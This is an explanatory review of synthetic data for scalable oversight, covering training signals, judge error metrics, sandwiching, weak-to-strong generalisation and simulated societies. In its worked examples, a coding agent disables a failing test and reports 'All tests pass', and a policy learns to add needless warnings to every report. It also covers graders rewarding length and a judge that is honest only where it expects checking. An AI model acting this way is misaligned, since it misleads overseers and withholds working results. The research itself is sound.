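# Synthetic data for scalable oversight: training signal from simulated scenarios, debate and self-revision

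## Why oversight data is generated, and how it reaches the model

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. Synthetic data is training data produced by models, programs or simulations rather than recorded from people. The two now overlap because developers have models write the test situations, criticisms, corrected answers and verdicts that other models learn from.

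AI agents can produce more code than anyone can check by reading. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. Reading them once, at ten lines a minute for forty hours a week, would take about forty weeks. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, the company behind the agents' model, read some of the output but relied mostly on tests and automated review. The tests came from an existing suite with a million assertions, which most work done by agents lacks. For the review, further copies of the model checked the changed lines under instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They caught real faults, including one that would have released the same piece of memory twice.

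*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions of scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues framed it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues framed it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The Bun rewrite fits the 2016 definition better, because a competent programmer could follow any one page of it but there are far too many pages to read. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

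Figures from software development also suggest that human review is struggling to keep up with AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, automated review overtook human review within months, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat, but that rate only counts faults that somebody noticed. In popular open-source projects, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of changes proposed by AI agents had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the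 company's merged code, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck. The company estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Training faces the same shortage of competent attention. Developers have long paid people to write good answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, argue that this stops working as models improve. Annotators skilled enough to teach the model anything become expensive, and their judgements get worse because they can no longer tell which answer is better. A model can supply millions of judgements, but that doesn't guarantee they are good.

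### Three forms of training signal

The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the person or model whose verdict counts. What the judge or anyone else knows can reach the policy only as an example to imitate, a preference between two answers, or a numerical reward.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy on prompts paired with good answers, making it more likely to produce those answers word by word. The training text doesn't have to be an answer. Anthropic has also fine-tuned models on generated documents, including fictional stories.

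A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label showing which one the judge preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the trained model close to it. The pair doesn't record whether the preferred answer was good, so if both answers were wrong, DPO still trains the model towards the preferred one.

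A reward is a score for an answer that the policy itself wrote. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm weights two answers by +0.5 and two by −0.5. If all four score 0, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The score may come from a program, a person, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained on preference pairs to predict the judge's choice.

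*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) compares forms of training data, such as examples and rewards, by what each makes the policy learn. If 1,024 different answers would all be acceptable, an example singles out one of them. Specifying which one takes 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024), although the choice makes no difference to the task. A pass-or-fail reward treats all 1,024 alike, so Li and colleagues conclude that rewards should generalise better. The argument is good when the policy sometimes succeeds, but if it never does, every reward is zero and a single example is more useful.

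When a model supplies the verdicts, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a written set of principles (the constitution) guides the model's critiques and verdicts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) rightly describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude also uses the document to construct conversations, responses and rankings of responses for training later models. Yet Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both statements can be true only if "protocols" means structured procedures such as debate and excludes AI feedback guided by principles.

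Any judge makes mistakes, and a policy tends to find them during training. Exploiting those mistakes to earn reward, instead of doing the task well, is called reward hacking. Li and colleagues report a case from their own work in which the model in training was itself a grader, learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct solutions came from a model family that writes at length and all the incorrect ones from a terser family, so the grader learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced set of solutions stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking of the mathematics. Rebalancing the sources fixed the problem. Without the balanced set, the grader could have been used to train other models, which would have learned to write at length.

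### One item from scenario to test

For example, a generator model might write a 4,000-step log of a coding agent working on a shop's payment system. At step 2,311, the agent fails to get a refund test to pass and switches the test off. The policy receives the log along with a question from a manager, who asks whether the work is ready to release.

The generator planted the fault, so its location is recorded. This gives the item a ground truth, meaning a correct label that does not depend on the judge. The scenario's weakness is that planted faults are neater than the failures of real agents. If every planted fault is a disabled test, the policy learns to search logs for disabled tests. A log may also look so artificial that the policy treats it as an evaluation and behaves differently elsewhere.

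The policy's first answer is "All tests pass. Ready to release." Every test that ran did pass, so the answer is misleading but not plainly false, which makes it a useful item. Many first answers are less useful because some have nothing wrong with them and others are so garbled that correcting them teaches the policy only to write clearly.

A critic, a model that looks for faults in an answer, then reads the log and flags step 2,311. Developers could instead stage a debate, in which one model argues for release and another against, and the judge checks only the steps they quote. A critic built from the same model as the policy may miss what the policy missed, and any critic may report faults that are not there. In a debate, the more skilful model can win even with the worse case.

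The policy then revises its answer to say that the tests that ran do pass, but that the agent disabled the refund test and nobody should release the code until someone repairs it. The judge compares the two versions and prefers the second, perhaps only because it is longer or sounds more cautious. After a few thousand such verdicts, the policy adds a warning to every report, including reports on code that works.

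A filter then determines whether the item is fit for training. A program can check whether the log contains a disabled test at step 2,311 and discard the item if the verdict contradicts the log. *AutoSFT* (2026), a system that generates training data for instruction-following, has three checks: a program that tests whether the answer meets the stated constraint, an independent review of its meaning, and a search for word sequences that also occur in the evaluation sets. But if a filter drops every item with an uncertain verdict, mostly easy items remain. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* that a search for shared word sequences misses paraphrases.

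The surviving data can be used for training in three ways. The revised answer alone is an example for SFT, the original and revised answers together are a pair for DPO, and the judge can score new answers to the same question for reinforcement learning. The main danger with reinforcement learning is reward hacking, while with SFT it is that the policy learns the tone of a careful report without learning to read the log.

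Finally, developers test the policy on logs that the generator did not create or alter, ideally real logs in which engineers later found the fault. If they test on more logs from the same generator, the policy will score well, but they will learn very little because it may only have learned patterns specific to that generator.

### The 2024 proposal

Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Stanford University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a survey of synthetic data in April 2024. It covers uses from mathematics to translation and devotes one paragraph of its closing section to scalable oversight. Liu and colleagues observe that existing methods each simulate a single kind of interaction, such as debate, reflection or revision. They suggest that new methods could cover more comprehensive scenarios and media other than text, such as images. They also suggest that developers,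 who control what they generate, can "probably provide more targeted oversights with less synthetic data".

Liu and colleagues presented this as a research direction. They did not test it, propose a way to measure whether scenarios cover enough, or estimate how much targeting might reduce the data needed. In support, they cited one study that had found problems in simulations of narrow scenes and another that had found problems in over-simplified ones. Elsewhere in the survey, they warned that preference data that fails to reflect the nuances of human judgement may leave models easier to manipulate into breaking their own rules.

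The case for wider coverage is fairly strong. Li and colleagues show that when a verdict depends only on the prompt and the answer, repeating the same pair gives the policy no new information, whereas an unfamiliar kind of prompt can. Ten thousand logs with a disabled test are less useful than a few hundred logs with different faults. But the argument holds only if the verdicts on unfamiliar prompts are right, and a judge is most likely to be wrong on those prompts. A developer who widens the scenarios without improving the judge may spread the judge's errors over more of the policy's behaviour.

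Targeting has since moved from suggestion to practice, at least in some fields. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains tool-using agents on tasks built from the current policy's failures, and *AutoSFT* reads the evaluation results after each round and generates examples only for skills that the existing data doesn't cover well enough. Both depend on tasks with verifiable outcomes, such as whether a tool call succeeded or whether a text avoids commas. *ADE* (2026), which generates data for normative and emotional judgements in Chinese schools, has no such check and starts from the premise that synthetic supervision of this kind is hard to assess. The targeted part of the proposal has therefore advanced furthest in fields where people least needed help with oversight.

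### What generated data can add

Generated data adds examples. It adds reliable supervision only if some step of the process knows or checks more than the judge alone. Li and colleagues put a version of this into mathematics. Let X stand for whatever makes answers to a task correct, Z_t for the model after t rounds of training, and S for any signal from outside the model, such as a test result. Write I(A; B) for the amount of information, in bits, that A carries about B. Then

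$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information the outside signal provides about correct answers beyond what the model already contains. If the model trains only on its own answers and its own evaluations of them, that term is zero, and the next model can contain at most as much information about the task as the previous one. In practice it usually contains a little less, because each round loses some information to sampling and imperfect training.

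Li and colleagues saw this happen to a judge that they trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, with no outside standard to correct it. The judge saw the same answers each round but accepted fewer each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked reasonable on its own. Inconsistency did less harm. Another of their judges scored 1,000 answers 16 times each and gave identical verdicts on every point for only 24% of them, yet training on its rewards still worked, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady bias accumulates. The paper reports both cases briefly, from the team's own unfinished work, so they illustrate the theory more than they confirm it.

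The inequality also doesn't account for the effort needed to extract information, and much of scalable oversight depends on reducing that effort. People learn from mathematical proofs even though everything in a proof is already implicit in the axioms. Similarly, a critic that searches all 4,000 steps of a log adds no information to the log, but it can point the judge to the one step that matters, and the judge can check a single step. Debate and critique both rest on the hope that checking a fault is easier than finding it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that there is still too little evidence to rank debate against its rivals for supervising agents in real use.

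The invented item was easier for the developers because they knew in advance where the fault was. With a real log, no file records the right answer. The developers can rerun the tests and have a critic search the steps, but if neither finds a fault, the judge cannot tell whether the log is clean or a fault was missed.

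## Checking the judge on tasks with known answers

Developers who cannot tell whether a log is clean also cannot tell how often their judge is wrong about logs. They therefore try out a new procedure on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of tests shows which answers are right. The judge reaches its verdicts without access to the key or tests, as it would on a task nobody can check. The developers then check its verdicts against them.

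The answer key also has to stay out of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge, and used the reference answers only for evaluation. If the answers had supplied the reward, the experiment would have tested ordinary training on verified answers, which needs no oversight method. The key can also influence training if researchers use it to stop when the policy's accuracy peaks. They could not do this on a task whose answers can't be checked, so a fair test has to count any decline after the peak against the method.

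### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the best-known version of this design, sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then mark the result. If the non-experts failed, the researchers change the method and repeat the exercise. The aim is a method that works for non-experts on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to mark the work of a model that outperforms every expert.

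Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many specialist subjects. Another answered 100 questions from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. This group had five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story.

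| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either the model or the people did alone. They did this partly by asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, and demanding quotations they could look up in the story.

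The experiment was small, and its design somewhat favored the method. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy barely rose between the first half and the second. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided. The design requires participants who need help, but excluding the others makes it harder to notice if the model helps nobody.

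The participants' overconfidence is more worrying for anyone who wants to train on such verdicts. When their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If a filter had kept only these most confident labels, almost one in five of the MMLU labels it kept would still have been wrong.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-expert people with a small model. This made the experiment cheap enough to repeat across many sizes of model. The OpenAI team first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap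 recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over its supervisor as a share of the largest gain available:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative PGR.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. When a supervisor at about GPT-2's level trained GPT-4, the PGR on standard language tasks was typically about half. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already knows much of what it needs from its original training, so the labels only have to indicate the task. They also added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the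 median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The team also tried to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. There the PGR was only about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. This is the task closest to building a judge, so we can infer little about judges from the headline figure of 80%.

Students also learned their supervisors' errors. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers, and the team rightly called this cheating. They had also consulted the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks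 out of development.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns that long training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in its own statistical framework, that a student trained on weak labels is not guaranteed to converge on the right answers, however much data it gets. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), supervisors labeled data unlike their training data, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. Oversight of new capabilities will often involve this kind of shift, because people will be judging work unlike anything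 they learned to judge.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is hard to compare across papers because each paper chooses its own lower baseline. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but their lower baseline is a policy trained with the judge alone, and the gain is about two percentage points of accuracy.

### Measuring the judge's errors

PGR scores the trained model. To score the judge, developers sort its verdicts into four counts. True positives (TP) are right answers that it accepts and false negatives (FN) are right answers that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects. The two error rates are

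$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, flatters a judge that simply agrees. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use macro-F1 for this reason. It scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and takes the plain average, so that the rarer kind counts equally:

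$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

The judge that accepts everything gets 0.82 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{right} \times \text{wrong} \times \text{accepted} \times \text{rejected}}}$$

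The words under the square root stand for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, answers the judge accepted and answers it rejected. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. For the judge that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is usually treated as 0.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and earns a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts. After training against this judge, it writes another 1,000 answers, and 700 are again right.

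| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 665 | 686 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 35 | 14 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 120 | 240 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 180 | 60 |
| Mean reward | 0.785 | 0.926 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 2% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The policy has only learned to make its wrong answers more acceptable, though someone who saw only the reward would think it had improved a great deal. The incentive to be right has also shrunk. At the start, a right answer earned 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.40, but by the end the difference has fallen from 0.55 to 0.18. Kenton and colleagues saw much the same thing when they trained their policy without debate. The reward rose while the judge's MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy eventually fell as well.

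They treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. That is sensible, but the MCC can also fall without reward hacking. If the policy had improved to 900 right answers and the judge had kept its original error rates of 40% and 5%, the MCC would have dropped from 0.61 to 0.54. Developers should therefore read the MCC alongside the two error rates.

### Why accepting wrong answers is usually worse

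Elasky and colleagues argue that a false positive teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward. They did not train a policy to test this, but the arithmetic of reinforcement learning mostly supports their claim. Suppose all four of a policy's answers to a hard question are wrong and the judge accepts one. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the algorithm pushes the policy towards the accepted wrong answer with a weight of +0.75. If one of the four is right but the judge rejects all four, every score is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

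The two errors also have different effects over a long training run. A wrong answer that earns reward becomes more common, so the judge repeats the mistake more often. When the judge rejects one kind of right answer, the policy can move to another kind that the judge accepts.

If a judge rejects every report that admits uncertainty, the policy will stop admitting uncertainty, even when doing so is the only honest answer. A judge that rejects nearly everything, like the one Li and colleagues trained on its own verdicts, also leaves the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

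### Testing protocols in artificial worlds

Experiments with answer keys only cover problems that people or models can already solve, and a procedure that works on those may fail on larger ones. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate favour honesty even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, but their proofs rest on assumptions that are hard to verify for a real research question. Synthetic scalable oversight, a technique from 2026, is intended as a middle ground between such experiments and proofs.

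Its developers replace a problem with a graph and train tiny models inside it. In their mathematical version, the nodes are claims that some theorem is true or false, and the links record how much a proof of one claim would help with another. A program draws a random graph, fixes every truth value and hides these values. Agents then try to prove claims, conjecture new ones and publish results, and a rule determines how much each agent earns. The models have fewer than 10,000 parameters. Dozens of training runs therefore take only minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors, which makes it practical to search for good rules automatically. From about 4,000 candidates, the search found one under which agents proved the target theorems more efficiently than under any of three rules the developers wrote by hand.

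The technique allows larger problems than experiments on language models do, because a program can generate a graph far too large for anyone to solve and still have every answer on record. It also requires weaker assumptions than theory does, since researchers need to know only what a typical problem looks like statistically, while a proof may need strict conditions on a whole class of problems.

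The developers acknowledge that it is hard to know what a typical problem looks like. They suggest tuning the graphs to real data such as mathlib, a large library of formally checked mathematics. But mathematicians only add theorems worth recording, and a graph without useless theorems would make rewarding agents for proving anything at all look like a good idea. The developers have not yet used the trained agents to direct real language models, and their version for debate is only a design.

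That design also assumes away much of the problem. It defines the right answer as whatever the judge would conclude after hearing every possible argument, so a consistently biased judge counts as correct. The simulated judge also combines the arguments it has heard without error, so no debater can win by writing at length or sounding confident. At best, the method can test whether a debate brings out the arguments that matter. The developers next aim to reproduce the rankings of debate procedures from natural-language experiments on questions with known answers, so validating the method still requires checkable tasks.

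### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Suppose a procedure keeps a judge accurate throughout training on mathematics. To conclude that it will do the same for research plans or ethical advice, we have to assume that the judge makes similar mistakes on those tasks and that the policy exploits them in similar ways.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a problem has one final answer and a capable judge can work it out alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that flattering or merely plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones where no objective answer exists. Calculating MCC also requires counting the wrong answers the judge accepted, and on value judgements informed people may disagree about which answers are wrong. Developers can use the majority view of a panel, but MCC then measures agreement with the panel.

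Mathematics may be harder to judge than a safety report in one respect. The judge in these experiments had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed working can still lead to a right answer, so a judge that spotted a flaw might still have had to solve the whole problem. When reviewing a safety report, finding one serious flaw may be enough.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments check only whether the judge accepted or rejected correctly, not whether it found the real error. Their collection of expert-annotated solutions covers medicine and surgery, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. One part consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict about a computer program but misidentify its errors. A judge that goes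 by length, like Li and colleagues' grader, can earn a high MCC where the bad proofs happen to be short, but there is no reason to expect this to work on questions about surgery.

Another objection is that the judge and policy are often similar models. Kenton's team used two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, with similar designs and training data. A person overseeing a far more capable system may fail in ways that testing such a pair can't reveal. The team replies that developers may well use one generation of models to judge the next, in which case they should test a judge that is similar to the policy but weaker.

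The reply answers the objection about similarity well, but it makes everything depend on the chain of generations. Burns and colleagues tested a short chain, in which each model labelled data for a larger one, with two sizes between the smallest and the largest. Compared with a single jump, the chain clearly helped on chess puzzles and helped a little on language tasks, but it made no difference on the preference task, which is the one most like judging.

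A chain also requires judges that are trying to judge well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* requires that AI systems not be scheming against people, and that they be sufficiently aligned and effective at the work, before people let them align their successors. An answer key measures only effectiveness. A scheming judge could mark honestly wherever it suspected a key existed and dishonestly elsewhere, and still get a high MCC on mathematics.

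Developers can at least test whether a judge's accuracy carries over between fields where answers can be checked. They could finalize a procedure on mathematics, then run it once, unchanged, on surgical questions whose answers only outside experts know. A sharp fall in MCC would be a strong reason not to trust the procedure where no expert can check the results.

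## Generating scenarios and simulated interactions

Once developers know how often a judge errs, they need situations for it to judge, and recorded ones are limited. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that letting a model practise in the real world can be expensive, be dangerous or breach privacy, and that real situations can't be reset for another try. Developers therefore generate scenarios and, increasingly, whole settings in which a model acts and other participants respond.

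### From a situation to an episode

Suppose the policy now handles refunds for the shop in the earlier example. A customer wants a refund for a blender he bought 40 days ago, but the shop accepts returns only within 30 days of purchase.

The developers first choose the situation, here a low-stakes conflict between a customer's wish and an employer's rule. They then choose the participants: the customer, the policy model, and perhaps a manager who can allow exceptions. Each should have different information, so that the policy model needs to ask questions. The customer knows that he dropped the blender, but the policy model has only the order record.

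The developers then choose which actions the policy can take. If it can only grant or refuse a refund, they cannot tell whether it would have consulted the manager. They also decide when the episode ends, such as when the customer leaves or after 12 turns. A tight turn limit favours policies that guess over policies that ask questions. Finally, the developers decide what to record. They can use a check of the refund against the shop's rules as a reward, the transcript of a good episode as a training example, and two endings to the same conversation as a preference pair.

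Li, Jin and colleagues write an environment as a list of seven items:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, including facts the policy hasn't been given, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $\mathcal{O}$ gives the probability of each one. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. The policy learns to maximise the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The formula describes a single environment, so developers have to plan separately which environments to build.

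### Stable Alignment: comments from a simulated society

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Stable Alignment. The method is based on the idea that people learn social norms from other people's reactions, whereas a language model learns from text alone. Ruibo Liu is the first author of both this paper and the 2024 survey that called for more comprehensive scenarios. The conference version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*.

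The team built societies of 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Each agent was a language model with a memory of its past answers.

1. An agent receives a question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. It looks up the most similar question in its memory and drafts an answer consistent with what it said then.
2. A random selection of other agents read the draft. They rate it from 1 to 7 for how well it fits shared social values and for how much they would like to keep talking to its author, and they give reasons.
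3. The first agent revises its answer in the light of these comments and stores the new version in its memory.
4. An observer model without a memory rates the draft and the revision.

The simulation ends when the product of the two average ratings stops rising. The team ran three societies, one using GPT-4 and two using older OpenAI models, with ChatGPT as the observer. The 9,662 questions came from an Anthropic dataset.

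The records became about 169,000 training samples of three kinds. Imitation data lists several answers to one question with their ratings. Self-critique data trains the policy to write the feedback on a given answer. Realignment data includes a bad answer in the prompt and trains the policy to write both the feedback and a better answer.

The policy learned to write feedback by ordinary SFT. For imitation and realignment, the team used an objective that works on small batches of answers to the same question:

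$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\}$$

Here $J_i$ is the SFT loss on answer $i$, which is low when the policy assigns that answer a high probability, and $r_i$ is the answer's rating. Suppose the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2, another has a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.5, and $M$ is 0.1. The required gap between the losses is $0.1 \times (7 - 3) = 0.4$, but the actual gap is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.1. With the team's $\lambda$ of 0.2, that adds 0.02 to the total loss. The penalty disappears when the gap reaches 0.4. The required gap grows with the difference in ratings, so a large rating error does more damage than a small one.

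The team trained LLaMA, a long-outdated Meta model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison methods could use the same simulated data. People rated answers to 200 test questions from 1 to 10, then rated answers to an adversarial version that attached a bad answer to each question. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

| Method | Ordinary questions | Bad answer attached | TruthfulQA (%) |
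|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no further training | 4.34 | 3.28 | 28 |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained to follow instructions) | 5.49 | 2.52 | 30 |
| Alpaca with SFT on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 5.69 | 5.22 | 31 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight (feedback in words) | 6.13 | 5.72 | 29 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 36 |
| RRHF (learning from rankings) | 6.40 | 6.24 | 38 |
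| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 40 |
| with self-critique | 6.56 | 6.59 | 47 |
| with self-critique and realignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 60 |

The advantage is largest on the adversarial questions, and most of it appears with the realignment stage. But the realignment data has the same form as the adversarial test, a question followed by a bad answer, so the result is good evidence of resistance to that attack and weak evidence about other attacks.

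The simulated society may have mattered less than one would expect from its size. When the team generated the data with a single agent, the model scored 7.22 on ordinary questions, achieving 93% of the improvement over Alpaca. On a separate test of toxic prompts, it achieved only about 29%. The other 99 agents may have added so little on ordinary questions because of their prompts, which give each agent its number and its earlier answer to a similar question, but no occupation, background or interests. All the agents also rate answers by the same short definition of social values, so their agreement is closer to one model agreeing with itself than to a consensus among a hundred people. Liu, Yang and colleagues warn that such simulations may mostly reflect mainstream judgements, and that theirs treats social norms as fixed.

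In later work, Cao and colleagues describe an extension in which characters with different social roles pursue goals over several turns.

### MATRIX: one model plays every part

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does without the stronger models. In its simulator, MATRIX, the model being trained plays all the characters. They act out what would happen if somebody followed an answer, whereas the characters in Stable Alignment comment on the answer.

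Suppose the model's first reply to the cash-register question explains how to do it. The model splits the reply into steps and gives them to a character who stands for the user. It invents other characters, perhaps a manager and a cashier, and objects whose state is recorded in text, such as a till holding £400. A modulator, which is the same model under another prompt, then checks whether each action is possible, updates the till, notes any harm and decides who would find out. The manager might see that £100 is missing but not who took it, and blame the cashier. The simulation can include deception and this consequence of it only because characters don't see every action.

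The scene ends when no character has anything left to do, or when the user's next step no longer makes sense. Pang and colleagues allowed at most four roles and 12 interactions. The model reads a summary of the scene, criticises its first reply and rewrites it, without the written principles that guide Constitutional AI. Simulating a scene before every answer is slow, so the team fine-tuned the model to answer directly, training it on rewritten replies to 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests and on dialogues from the simulations.

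With GPT-4 as the judge, the tuned 30-billion-parameter model beat Stable Alignment in 73% to 80% of comparisons on four sets of mostly harmful requests. On one of those sets, it beat another method, RLCD, by only 44% to 41%. Across 875 ratings, people also preferred a tuned 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 on harmful requests, though this doesn't show that the model is better in general. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the larger model scored 6.99 both before and after training.

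In one of the team's experiments, a model trained only on harmless replies beat the original model in 89.3% of comparisons when it answered directly, but in only 21.4% when it ran a MATRIX simulation first. A model that has learned to refuse requests from thieves probably also refuses to play a thief in a simulation. Adding helpful replies and simulation dialogues to the training data raised the win rate with simulation to 95.6%.

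Pang and colleagues also prove that MATRIX outperforms Constitutional AI under certain conditions. Much of this advantage comes from the proof's assumptions that Constitutional AI applies one fixed criticism to every request, and that all of MATRIX's criticisms together work at least as well as any one of them.

The MATRIX team acknowledges that the method only brings out what the model already knows about social norms. This can still help, for the same reason that a critic helps a judge who already has the log. But if the model doesn't know that two medicines interact badly, its simulation will show a patient taking both without harm.

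### Simulated users for training agents

An agent that books travel or handles refunds works over many turns with a user who may explain the task badly. Developers often have an ordinary assistant model play this user, but assistants are trained to be clear and helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed agent on a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users.

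The team, mostly at Meta, trained a dedicated user simulator in three stages. They first trained a model on human conversations with assistants to predict the human's next message. They then trained it on a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. After this stage, the simulator writes a private thought before each public message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits that people show in real conversations, such as not stating their standards, gradually changing what they want, or not answering a request for clarification.

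The team placed these habits in customer-support cases with records and rules. A simulated customer can withhold only facts that the case gives them, and an impossible request must conflict with a written policy. The reward depends on whether the habit appears, comes at a suitable moment, sounds natural and fits the task. Announcing the habit instead of acting on it lowers the reward.

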